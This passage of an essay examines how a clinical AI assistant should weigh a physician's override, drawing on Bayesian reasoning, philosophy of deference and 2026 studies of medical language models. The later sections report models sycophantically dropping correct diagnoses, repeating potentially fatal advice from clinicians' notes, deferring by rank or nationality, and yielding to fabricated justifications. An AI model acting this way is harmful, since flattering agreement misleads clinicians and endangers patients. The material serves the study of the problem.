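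Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds. The odds that the AI is right start at 4 to 1. The override is 20/70 as likely if the AI is right as if it is wrong, so the odds fall to 4 × 20/70, or about 1.14 to 1. The AI should still lean slightly towards its own view. A bare "I disagree" from Dr. Parker could therefore justify a large drop in PE-TER's confidence without justifying a switch to her plan.

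If she then types the same thing again and the AI applies the same factor, its confidence drops to 25%. After the third time, it drops to about 9%. The AI has counted one opinion three times. A physician could talk an assistant out of a correct diagnosis this way even if each update looked reasonable. A second physician who independently reached the same view would add new evidence.

An explained override needs similar care. If the black stools are Dr. Parker's only reason for objecting, PE-TER should update only on the stools. Lowering its confidence again because of the objection would count the stools twice.

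The 20% and 70% matter more than the starting confidence. On a ward where physicians dismiss 90% of all comments, whether good or bad, a dismissal is no evidence that the AI is wrong, so it should stay at 80%. A hospital would have to estimate these rates from its own overrides by checking afterwards who was right. That is feasible for a diagnosis that a later scan confirms, but much harder for a decision like Dr. Parker's, where the patient may do well under either plan.

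### Whether to speak again

An AI that is 53% sure could reasonably repeat its concern or let it rest. The choice depends on what is at stake and whether speaking would change anything. A simple rule is to speak again if

p·q1·H1 > (1 − p)·q2·H2 + c

where p is the chance that the AI is right. If it is right and speaks, the physician changes course with probability q1 and the patient avoids a harm of size H1. If it is wrong and speaks, she changes course with probability q2 and the patient suffers a harm of size H2. The last term, c, is the cost of interrupting her, including the attention she will no longer give to the next message.

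Suppose p = 0.53, as in the example, and q1 = 0.4, q2 = 0.3, H2 = 10 and c = 2, with harm measured on an arbitrary scale. If the AI is worried about a grave harm, with H1 = 100, the left side is about 21 and the right side is about 3.4, so it should speak. If H1 is only 10, the left side is about 2.1 and the right side is still about 3.4, so it should drop the matter. The two sides are equal when H1 is about 16.

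The same minor concern was worth raising before the override, when p was 0.8, because the left side was 3.2 and the right side 2.6. The physician's disagreement lowered p enough to reverse the answer, so an assistant that raises a minor concern once and then drops it is behaving consistently.

For a grave concern, with H1 = 100, speaking up is worthwhile as long as the AI has a better than 12% chance of being right. An assistant that thinks the physician is probably correct can therefore still have good reason to ask about a possible fatal overdose, but it should say how unsure it is. If it exaggerates its confidence to get her attention, it is likely to raise q2, the chance that she gives way when it is wrong, which automation bias may already have made high.

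Repeating an argument also tends to help less each time. Once Dr. Parker has read and answered it, seeing it again will rarely change her mind. If q1 and q2 both fall to 0.04, even the grave concern comes out at 2.1 against 2.2. A new fact or a better question could raise q1 again.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule needs p to be well calibrated. Suppose the AI reports 80% but is right in only 60 of 100 such cases. The same override should then lower its probability to 30%, but the AI will calculate 53%. For a harm of 20, it would speak because it calculates 4.2 against 3.4, when the correct figures, 2.4 against 4.1, favour silence. Atwell and colleagues reduced updating errors by first correcting a model's initial probabilities against known outcomes, then carrying that correction through to its updated probabilities. They also point out that sycophancy can accidentally help a model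 that updates too little, by pushing it further in the direction it should have moved anyway. A developer who looked only at final answers could mistake this for good judgement.

Errors that the AI and the physician share are harder to detect. If the AI learned from charts that physicians wrote, it may have picked up their blind spots, and physicians will then fail to object when an objection is most needed. An assistant that reconsiders only when somebody overrides it would never reconsider these errors. Pozzi and colleagues use the term "false confirmation" for cases in which a clinician and an AI agree and are both wrong. The agreement strengthens the clinician's mistaken belief, and nobody looks for the error.

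The rule also puts every harm on one scale, which somebody has to choose. In the embolism case, H1 is mostly the harm of another clot and H2 mostly the harm of a bleed. A patient who dreads a bleed twice as much as a clot might put H1 at 50 and H2 at 100. The left side is then 10.6 and the right side 16.1, so PE-TER should stay quiet. If it doesn't know how the patient weighs the two, it can ask Dr. Parker whether they have discussed it. Some harms, such as treating a frightened patient against their wishes, don't belong on the same scale as bleeding, and no value of H1 should justify them. The rule is most useful for disputes about facts and forecasts in which everyone agrees on what a bad outcome would be.

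### Should the physician defer to the AI?

Philosophers have mostly asked how far a physician should defer to the AI. Their answers also matter for how the assistant should treat an override, because if a physician ought to defer, the assistant should give little weight to that physician's disagreement when it comes without an explanation.

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, assume that AI systems will eventually be more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than practitioners in particular fields of medicine. They argue that a practitioner would then have a prima facie obligation to align her verdict with the AI's. A general practitioner who is unsure about a brain scan should adopt the opinion of an expert in reading such scans. If an AI outperforms that expert in every respect that made the expert worth following, the general practitioner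 should follow the AI instead.

"Prima facie" means that other considerations can outweigh the obligation. Bjerring and Busch mention practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, and a possible patient right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. Their main conclusion is that a practitioner who meets the obligation will violate central ideals of patient-centred medicine, because she and the patient can't properly deliberate about an opaque system's verdict when neither can follow how the system reached it.

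Their conclusion assumes that the AI is better than the clinician, but one of their own examples shows how much that can depend on the information available. A system for referring patients with retinal disease had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The differences shrank considerably when clinicians also had the history and notes they would normally use. Dr. Parker has the history and notes, and she is also seeing the patient in person.

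Grote and Berens discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that give different diagnoses of a skin condition with similar confidence. They say that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice" because it was probably trained and validated on the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues also count Grote and Berens among the defenders of deference, but the two endorse it cautiously because they think the dermatologist will struggle to weigh the algorithm's diagnosis without knowing how the algorithm produced it. Their argument is also limited because the experts may have shared a mistake and none of them saw this patient.

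Pozzi and colleagues reply that good performance doesn't make a system an expert whom clinicians must follow. They say that researchers often exaggerate claims that AI outperforms doctors, and that defenders of deference treat the trained clinical eye as a second-rate source whose judgments need justifying whenever they differ from the machine's. The charge of exaggeration is now less convincing for diagnosis from written cases, where models have beaten physicians by wide margins. It is more convincing for treatment, because a recommendation to give anticoagulants isn't accurate or inaccurate in the way that a reading of a scan is.

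Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes two kinds of deference. In the first, pre-emption, the AI's verdict replaces the user's own reasons. The argument for pre-emption is that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own judgement will on average make you less accurate. Lange objects that even a superior source can miss something the user knows, and that people impressed by an AI's record may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Lange therefore favours the second kind, in which users add the AI's verdict to their other evidence, usually giving it a great deal of weight.

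In Lange's account a user should defer by default to an AI of proven superiority, but should withhold or revisit that deference in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the AI has been validated
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- the user has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider

PE-TER is assumed to perform about as well as human clinicians, so Dr. Parker, who disagrees with it, is a comparably reliable source. She has also heard about the patient's fear of bleeding, information that PE-TER may not have had.

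Lange wrote these conditions for people, but they also make sense in reverse. An assistant should give a physician's view real weight without letting it replace the evidence in the scan. It should give her view less weight if she is working outside her specialty or may not have seen a result that arrived an hour ago. If she may have missed a result, the assistant should show it to her before concluding anything from her override.

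### The case for leaving the physician out

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla made a much stronger claim in JAMA. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in the cognitive parts of medicine: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and his colleagues expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030.

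Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports. Their financial interest is a reason to check their evidence closely, but some of it is strong. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) cites another comparison, in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92% and physicians using GPT-4 had 76%. Newer models have replaced both o3 and GPT-4, so these scores probably understate what AI can now do on such cases.

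Emanuel and colleagues base their argument about overrides on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that physician-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues blame this partly on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency appears in about three-quarters of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. They also expect physicians to lose skills as they rely more on AI, which would make their corrections worse.

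*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that, on complex medical reasoning, AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI. It notes that this contradicts what it calls the fundamental theorem of informatics, that a person and a computer together beat either alone, but adds that the studies showing this don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. epocrates similarly objects that nearly all the data come from written cases and simulations, where nobody has to get the history from a confused patient. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

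Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, raises a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Decades of research on quality of care have shown that improving a measurable step, such as following a guideline, doesn't always leave patients better off. Ranji wants comparisons in real clinics that measure clinical outcomes, safety and patients' experience before AI replaces anyone. That seems right as a condition for removing the physician. It is a weaker argument against an AI often keeping its diagnosis after an unexplained override, because that choice depends on whether the diagnosis is accurate.

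### Who is more accurate, and whether the errors overlap

An average over 106 experiments can't settle what an assistant should do with one override, but it does show that the assistant's designers need to know which side is better at the task. The framework *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* sorts tasks by which side is better and by whether human and AI errors overlap. The table uses invented figures to show how both factors affect the value of an override. It assumes that one side is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the other in 70, and that there are only two possible answers, so exactly one side is right whenever they disagree.

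| More accurate side | Errors | Disagreements per 100 cases | AI right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Independent | 34 | 27 (79%) | 63 of 66 (95%) |
| AI | Mostly shared | 24 | 22 (92%) | 68 of 76 (89%) |
| Physician | Independent | 34 | 7 (21%) | 63 of 66 (95%) |
| Physician | Mostly shared | 24 | 2 (8%) | 68 of 76 (89%) |

When the AI is more accurate than the physician and their errors are independent, it should usually keep its assessment after an override given without a reason. A physician who overrode it in all 34 disagreements would be right 70 times in 100, one who always followed it would be right 90 times, and one who overrode it only in the 7 cases where the override was sound would be right 97 times. That possible gain is the case for keeping a physician involved, but the meta-analysis suggests that people are poor at telling which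 overrides are sound. Asking what an objection is based on might help, because sound objections are more likely to come with a finding or an argument that somebody can check.

When the physician and the AI tend to make the same errors, they disagree less often, and the more accurate of the two is even more likely to be right when they do. Their agreement is also less reassuring. Both are wrong in 8 cases out of 100 instead of 3, and overrides won't reveal any of the 8 because the two agree. A hospital has to find those errors another way, such as reviewing a sample of cases in which the physician and the AI agreed.

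When the physician is more accurate than the AI, the AI should give way after an override. Its disagreement is still worth hearing once if their errors are independent, because the AI is right in 7 of the 34 disagreements. In the earlier worked example, with only two possible answers, the physicians would be right in 78 cases out of 100 and the AI in 80, so the override left the AI with a nearly even chance of being right.

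An assistant may be better than Dr. Parker at spotting a drug interaction and worse at judging how sick a patient looks, and a single recommendation can depend on both skills. An update to the model can also change how the two compare, so a hospital would have to keep measuring.

### The right to overrule

Most official guidance gives the physician the last word, and Pozzi and colleagues collect examples. The American Medical Association wants a person in the loop who can override an AI model's output, with few exceptions. The World Health Organization asks for the same ability, and the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, calls for a human to make any final decision that affects a person's life, where time and circumstances permit.

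The usual justification for letting physicians overrule the AI is that a person must remain in control to be answerable for the result. Pozzi and colleagues grant that overruling can also catch the AI's mistakes and speed up decisions, and that it may make patients more willing to accept AI in their care. In a survey of physicians by Sermo, an online physician network, 99% said they should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, answered the JAMA article in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) by asking whether anyone with chest pain would really want to "be treated by an LLM". His question is about what people may prefer, which matters, but it doesn't rebut the evidence on accuracy.

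Pozzi and colleagues complain that these documents state who may overrule an AI but rarely when they should. A physician who dislikes algorithms can overrule it as freely as one who has spotted an error. They illustrate the danger with a case from outside medicine, in which five people were seriously injured on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers after somebody overruled a computerised safety system. They concede that there is little research on patients harmed because someone overruled a correct AI.

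A physician's right to overrule the AI is compatible with much of what people who favor deferring to physicians believe, because it determines whose plan is followed without determining whose estimate is better.

### Leaving the disagreement open

Pozzi and colleagues think that deferring, overruling and asking another physician for a second opinion all rest on the mistaken premise that one side has to win. In their view, disagreement is often a sign of real uncertainty, and leaving it unresolved can be useful. The two sides may be responding to different things, and both may be partly right.

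Pozzi and colleagues list several responses to a disagreement besides accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. The physician can suspend her judgement and think again, repeat a test, gather more evidence, adjust a dose or refer the patient elsewhere. Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of anticoagulation, which neither she nor PE-TER first proposed. They don't regard that as overruling PE-TER, because its advice has changed what she does. They also argue that when Dr. Parker and PE-TER agree on the embolism but differ on the treatment, she takes on a duty of monitoring and transparency towards the patient.

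Much of this is persuasive, but a compromise isn't automatically safe. A short course of treatment could carry some risk of bleeding while protecting the patient less than a full course would, so it needs its own justification. The patient also needs a decision tonight. Leaving the disagreement unresolved is acceptable only if the plan can be changed later and somebody is watching for a reason to change it.

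Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should govern all such disagreements, because the sources of disagreement vary too much. That advice is sensible for a physician but harder for a developer to follow. An assistant that handles thousands of overrides will follow some policy even if no one has written it down, and an unwritten policy is harder to examine and correct. The rule for speaking again is at least compatible with their conclusion, since it only determines when the assistant raises the matter and does not resolve the disagreement.

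In the embolism case, the leg ultrasound that Dr. Parker has promised for the morning could provide such a reason. A clot in a leg vein would strengthen PE-TER's case considerably. If the veins are clear, its case would be weaker, and PE-TER should move towards her plan without waiting for her to object again.

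## What language models do when a physician pushes back

An assistant should revise its estimates sharply when Dr. Parker reports black stools and barely at all when she repeats herself, but language models don't reliably do this. In experiments published in 2026, some models adopted a physician's diagnosis and others kept their own, regardless of which was correct. Details such as the physician's nationality also affected their responses. Almost all of these experiments use cases with a known answer, so researchers can judge whether a model was right to change its answer. The results therefore apply better to disputes about facts than to a choice like Dr. Parker's between monitoring and anticoagulation.

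### Copying the physician's list

Lopez, Everett and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). They took 61 Case Records from the New England Journal of Medicine, which are difficult real cases published with an expert discussion, and removed the discussion. They then asked eight language models for a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a list of next steps. Users can adjust how much some of these models reason before answering, and counting each setting separately gave 21 configurations. Each configuration answered every case 20 times in each of three conditions.

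In one condition, the model received only the case. In another, it also received an expert's diagnoses and next steps, which included the correct diagnosis. In the third, it received the case and the notes of an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis. To write these notes, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Whenever the prompt included a clinician's notes, it also included instructions to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

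Every configuration still copied from the expert's list, to varying degrees. The share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the list rose from 65.8% to 93.5% once the model had been shown it. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The effect also appeared when the researchers gave GPT-4o notes that real doctors had written during the Tool to Teammate trial. The share of answers with at least three diagnoses in common then rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

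Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" for cases where material from the clinician enters the model's later answer, beyond what the model would have produced alone. They distinguish it from sycophancy because nothing in the answer signals agreement. Suppose Dr. Parker tells PE-TER that she is thinking of monitoring the patient, then asks for an independent opinion. If the reply includes monitoring, she can't tell whether PE-TER would have suggested it if she hadn't mentioned it.

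Steering helps when the physician is right. With the expert's notes, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. Much of this gain could come from copying, because the expert's list included the correct diagnosis. With the misleading notes, it appeared 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The rate fell 29.8 points for GPT-4o but did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

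These results don't establish that physicians' input does four times as much good as harm. The misleading notes left out the right diagnosis but didn't argue for a wrong one, so they were a fairly easy test. The balance of good and harm on a real ward would also depend on how often physicians miss the diagnosis and whether they consult the assistant mostly when they are unsure.

### Repeating harmful advice

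The misleading notes contained 246 next steps that could harm the patient, for example by delaying a necessary treatment or leading to a needless invasive procedure. Clinicians rated each one on the World Health Organization's scale of potential harm. The table gives the share of steps that a model repeated at least once in 20 attempts.

| Potential harm | Number of steps | Average of all configurations | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning |
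|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 59 | 58.4% | 89.8% | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| Moderate | 99 | 54.6% | 87.9% | 48.5% | 34.3% |
| Severe | 61 | 41.0% | 90.2% | 37.7% | 31.1% |
| Death | 27 | 32.1% | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% |

In 14 of the 21 configurations, the share fell steadily as the potential harm increased. Most models therefore filtered the worst advice to some extent, but they still repeated about a third of the potentially fatal steps.

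These percentages overstate what a physician would see, because she would normally read one answer, not 20. They also include harmful steps that the model might have suggested without the clinician's notes. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps, but its overlap with the harmful list rose by only about half a percentage point with the notes, so it would probably have suggested most of those steps anyway. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points, clearly because of the clinician's bad plan.

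### Arguing with the model

Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the model. They continued the conversations in which the model's list included the correct diagnosis, and asked the model to choose the most likely diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. Each argument, including those for a wrong diagnosis, gave five supporting points consistent with the case.

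This gives two measures. Corrigibility is the share of initially wrong answers that the model changed to the correct diagnosis, and resilience is the share of initially correct answers that it kept. In AI safety, "corrigibility" usually means, more broadly, accepting correction or shutdown by people.

GPT-4o changed its answer in 100% of the cases where it was initially wrong and 97% of the cases where it was initially right, so a physician could infer almost nothing from its agreement about whether she was right. LLaMA 3.3 behaved similarly. GPT-5 with reasoning enabled rejected most arguments, accepting only 26–28% of the correct ones and 6–7% of the wrong ones.

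GPT-5 with reasoning is clearly harder to persuade than GPT-4o, but that alone doesn't make its judgement better, since a program that never changed its answer would be perfectly resilient without using any judgement. The outcome that matters is the number of correct diagnoses after the argument, which depends on how often the physician is right when physician and model disagree. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 100 disagreements in which exactly one side is right. These figures are only an illustration, because each model made its errors on different cases.

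| Model | Switched when wrong (corrigibility) | Switched when right (100% minus resilience) | Right at the end, if the model starts right in 50 of 100 | Right at the end, if the model starts right in 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 52 | 22 |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 59 | 39 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 70 | 61 |
| GPT-5, longer reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 60 | 80 |
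| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 53 | 77 |
| A model that never switches | 0% | 0% | 50 | 80 |

If GPT-5 with longer reasoning is initially right in 80 of 100 disagreements, it also ends up right in 80 after the physician pushes back, because it accepts about five good corrections and abandons about five correct diagnoses. If the physician is right half the time, GPT-5 does better with its reasoning switched off, because it then accepts most of her corrections. The two versions are equally accurate when the model is initially right in about 60 of 100 disagreements.

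With reasoning on, GPT-5 was about four times as likely to switch its answer for a correct argument as for a wrong one, compared with about twice as likely with reasoning off. A switch is therefore better evidence that the physician is right when reasoning is on. But with reasoning on, GPT-5 also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments. Better judgement would mean accepting more correct arguments without accepting more wrong ones, and no setting of GPT-5 achieved that.

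The form of the argument mattered too, and it affected models in opposite ways. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 16.5% of cases when the clinician merely asserted a wrong one, and in 45.7% when the clinician gave supporting points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the correct diagnosis more often after a bare assertion (73.9%) than after a full argument (42.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement but scrutinize a stated reason. Even so, a model shouldn't abandon a correct diagnosis in almost three out of four cases because of an unexplained opinion. If a hospital had required physicians to give reasons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have abandoned fewer correct diagnoses and GPT-5 would have abandoned more.

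In 20 of the 21 configurations, models switched more readily to a plausible wrong diagnosis than to one that the test results contradicted or that no expert would consider. GPT-4o was among the 20, but it still switched in 78.5% of cases to diagnoses that an experienced clinician wouldn't have listed.

### Who is speaking

In a hospital, the assistant may know the rank of the person who objects. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, varied such details about the objector while keeping the patient the same. They tested GPT-4o (2024), Qwen3.7-plus (2026) and Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) on 308 multiple-choice questions about common clinical situations.

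The clinician's rank clearly affected both the old model and the new ones. When a clinician's answer differed from its own, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 3.5% of the time if the clinician was a medical student and 14.4% if the clinician was a specialist in the field. For GPT-4o, the rates were 2.0% and 12.8%. The rate for Qwen3.7-plus varied less. Giving a specialist's view more weight is reasonable, but a *correct* answer from a medical student lowered accuracy by 3.2 points in GPT-4o and 4.2 in Claude Sonnet 5, compared with no opinion. Ignoring students would have left accuracy unchanged, so these two models seem to have treated a student's support as evidence against an answer. An assistant that does this would give junior staff another reason not to speak up.

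A claimed track record was even more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues told the models that over nine earlier cases the physician had been right every time and the AI wrong every time. Claude Sonnet 5 then adopted the physician's answer 16.6% of the time, up from 4.1% with no record given. With the record, it accepted 69.5% of the physician's correct answers when its own had been wrong, and gave up 11.1% of its correct answers for wrong ones. If such a record were true, the model should defer, arguably more often than it did. But the cases never happened, and the model had no way to check. A hospital could supply a measured record itself and instruct the assistant to ignore any record that a user types into the chat.

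Some of the other cues have little to do with whether the physician is right. All three models gave the most weight to physicians from the United States. GPT-4o adopted American physicians' answers 6.4% of the time and Cameroonian physicians' answers 4.3%. It also adopted answers from a prestigious academic centre more than twice as often as answers from a rural community hospital, although the rural doctor may well have been the only one to examine the patient.

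Language models defer more to physicians than to laypeople. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the full evidence in 1,035 cases and asked for a diagnosis. It then presented the same wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. Accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 points lower when the opinion was attributed to clinicians. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini was still less accurate with the clinicians, at 64.9% against 71.8%.

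Clinicians are right more often than neighbours, so a model should take them more seriously. A test in which the clinicians are always wrong gives a model a lower score for doing so. It is more worrying that all seven models switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one more often than to no diagnosis, even though they were allowed to say they were unsure. The new answer was usually the one the clinicians had named. Models with extra medical training were no safer. Med42-70B, a medical model, reached 71.7% accuracy on one set of skin cases after hearing from the neighbours and 14.1% after hearing from the clinicians.

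### A plausible reason for a wrong answer

A physician's argument can sway a model much more than rank does. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that a wrong option was correct and asked it to write a clinician's justification. They then presented that justification to GPT-4o in a new conversation, after it had answered the question correctly. GPT-4o changed 1.2% of its correct answers when the clinician gave a wrong answer without justification, and 3.8% when the clinician also claimed authority. With the fabricated justification, it changed 31.2%, or 38.7% when the clinician also claimed authority.

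Sound explanations also corrected the model far more often than bare assertions did. When GPT-4o was wrong, a physician who only stated the right answer corrected it in 19.6% of cases, while one who added a sound explanation corrected it in 93.5%. So the model could distinguish good reasons from bad ones to a considerable extent, but not well enough to be safe. An assistant that ignored all arguments to avoid being misled by fabricated ones would lose far more corrections than it kept.

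GPT-4o gave way to 97% of wrong arguments in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, but to about 31% here. The question format probably isn't the reason. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found all of them easier to shift on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases, so GPT-4o should have given way more often in the multiple-choice test. Harder cases and better-written arguments are more likely explanations. A single figure for how easily a model gives way means little without a description of the test.

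### Several physicians and a guideline

Zhu and colleagues also varied how many people disagreed. In the version shown in the table, the message said only that the AI was wrong, without naming another answer. The figures show the share of initially correct answers that each model changed to a wrong one.

| Who disagrees | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
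| Three physicians | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Hospital review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| Three physicians, but a guideline supports the AI | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Review committee, but a guideline supports the AI | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Changing an answer because three physicians object isn't necessarily a fault. In the earlier worked example, three independent objections lowered an AI's confidence in its answer from 80% to about 9%. But the message here said only that the physicians were unanimous. It didn't say whether they had examined the patient separately or two of them had agreed with the third. The assistant should ask, because the second case is much closer to one opinion than to three.

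More surprisingly, one sentence stating that the current clinical practice guideline supported the AI's original diagnosis almost eliminated the effect of the pressure. The model was not given the guideline or its name, and it did not look the guideline up. The researchers tested the sentence only when the AI was right, but it quite possibly would also make the AI keep a wrong diagnosis. A safer design would retrieve the guideline and quote the relevant passage, so that both the assistant and the physician could check whether it applies to the patient.

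Fang and colleagues varied how many clinicians on a panel of five supported the correct diagnosis. Accuracy rose with each additional supporter, even when the majority stayed the same. In a version that kept the earlier conversation fixed, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62.4% with one supporter to 90.0% with four. With only one supporter, the newer Qwen3.8-27B was right in 46.0% of cases when given a one-sentence summary of the vote and in 63.8% when given five separate statements. A hospital that passes colleagues' opinions to an assistant should therefore probably include the minority view in its original wording, not just as a count.

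### Pressure over several turns

A physician who dislikes an answer may keep objecting. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Med-Stress, a test built around this situation. Nine models, none newer than 2025, faced three rounds of escalating pressure on 800 questions. The pressure took four forms: repeated doubt, an appeal to a senior doctor's authority, a plausible but false physiological argument, and a warning that the other answer was safer for the patient.

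GPT-4o answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at the start, the best score of the nine models, but kept only 41.5% of its correct answers on average. Repeated doubt alone overturned 16.2% of them by the third round. A simulated chief of medicine overturned 96.2%. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash combined strong medical knowledge with high stability, but GPT-4o's results show that knowledge doesn't guarantee stability. Larger models weren't always more stable either, since the small Qwen3-4B held its answers much better than Qwen3-30B.

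Zhu and colleagues found GPT-4o more stable when they repeated the same challenge for ten rounds. Plain disagreement made it change a correct answer at some point in 22.7% of conversations, usually after four or five rounds, but it often changed back. Naming a specific wrong answer caused fewer changes, but they tended to last. By the tenth round, accuracy on questions it had first answered correctly was 84.1% with a named alternative and 86.6% with plain disagreement. Claiming to be a senior physician made the challenge less effective, the opposite of the Med-Stress result, possibly because the Med-Stress messages escalated in response to the model's answers while these stayed the same.

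*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) examined how such factors combine, using 1.2 million trials of five open-weight models on 500 consumer-health questions. The models endorsed a false claim in 2.5% of trials when the user included it in the opening question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. At that later stage, the rate was 9.0% for users who claimed to be physicians and 5.1% for laypeople.

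Made-up references made the false claim more persuasive in an opening question but less persuasive in a follow-up, where its success rate fell from 8.7% with no source to 5.7% with several. Two of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and that reasoning contained more sentences assessing the user's claim and evidence at the follow-up stage. The fabricated justifications may have worked so well on GPT-4o because a fluent clinical argument can lack any single suspicious detail, whereas a citation to a nonexistent journal article provides one.

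Ping and colleagues also tested every model with and without the verified answer in its standing instructions. Having the answer helped only slightly. The models gave way in 6.3% of follow-up challenges with it and 7.8% without it. Retrieving the right information therefore doesn't ensure that a model will maintain its answer when a physician objects.

Patients also pressure models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models adopted a patient's mistaken belief about the diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations.

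### Old models and new ones

The most alarming numbers come from GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old. The results on fabricated justifications and ten rounds of pressure come from that model alone. The newest models that Lopez and colleagues tested were Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. None of these studies tested the flagship models released in autumn 2026.

Newer models seem harder to sway in some respects, but we can't assume the problem has gone away. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way to three physicians about four times as often as GPT-4o did. When Fang and colleagues tried their panels on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a small check of 50 cases, its accuracy still ranged from 62% to 96% depending on how many clinicians supported the correct diagnosis. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 resisted suggestions but also turned down good advice more often than Claude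 Sonnet 5, which suggests that some developers may have exchanged one weakness for the other. A hospital would have to test the model and reasoning setting it plans to use.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to get the AI's view before the physician gives hers. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that conform easily. It prevents content steering in the first answer and makes the model no harder to correct afterwards. The main drawback is that the physician may anchor on the AI's list. It also does nothing about later pressure. The models in Med-Stress all gave their own answers first, and many still abandoned them. The software should therefore save the first answer and keep it visible, so that a physician can see when the assistant has changed its position and ask why.

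Another option is to tell the model that the physician is unsure. Lopez and colleagues tried this on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by adding a sentence saying so before the clinician's notes and, separately, by describing the user as inexperienced in the model's instructions. Either change restored most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones. Averaged over these strategies, the share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in more than half of their attempts fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The changes worked less well on the most dangerous advice. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once before the change and between 37.0% and 51.9% after it.

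This works well when the physician is unsure, and an interface could ask her to say so. Adding the sentence automatically would misrepresent a physician who is confident for good reason. Calling every user inexperienced is also risky, given how GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 treated correct answers from medical students. The researchers tried these prompts only on a clinician's initial notes, not in the arguments that followed, so the prompts' effect on corrigibility is unknown.

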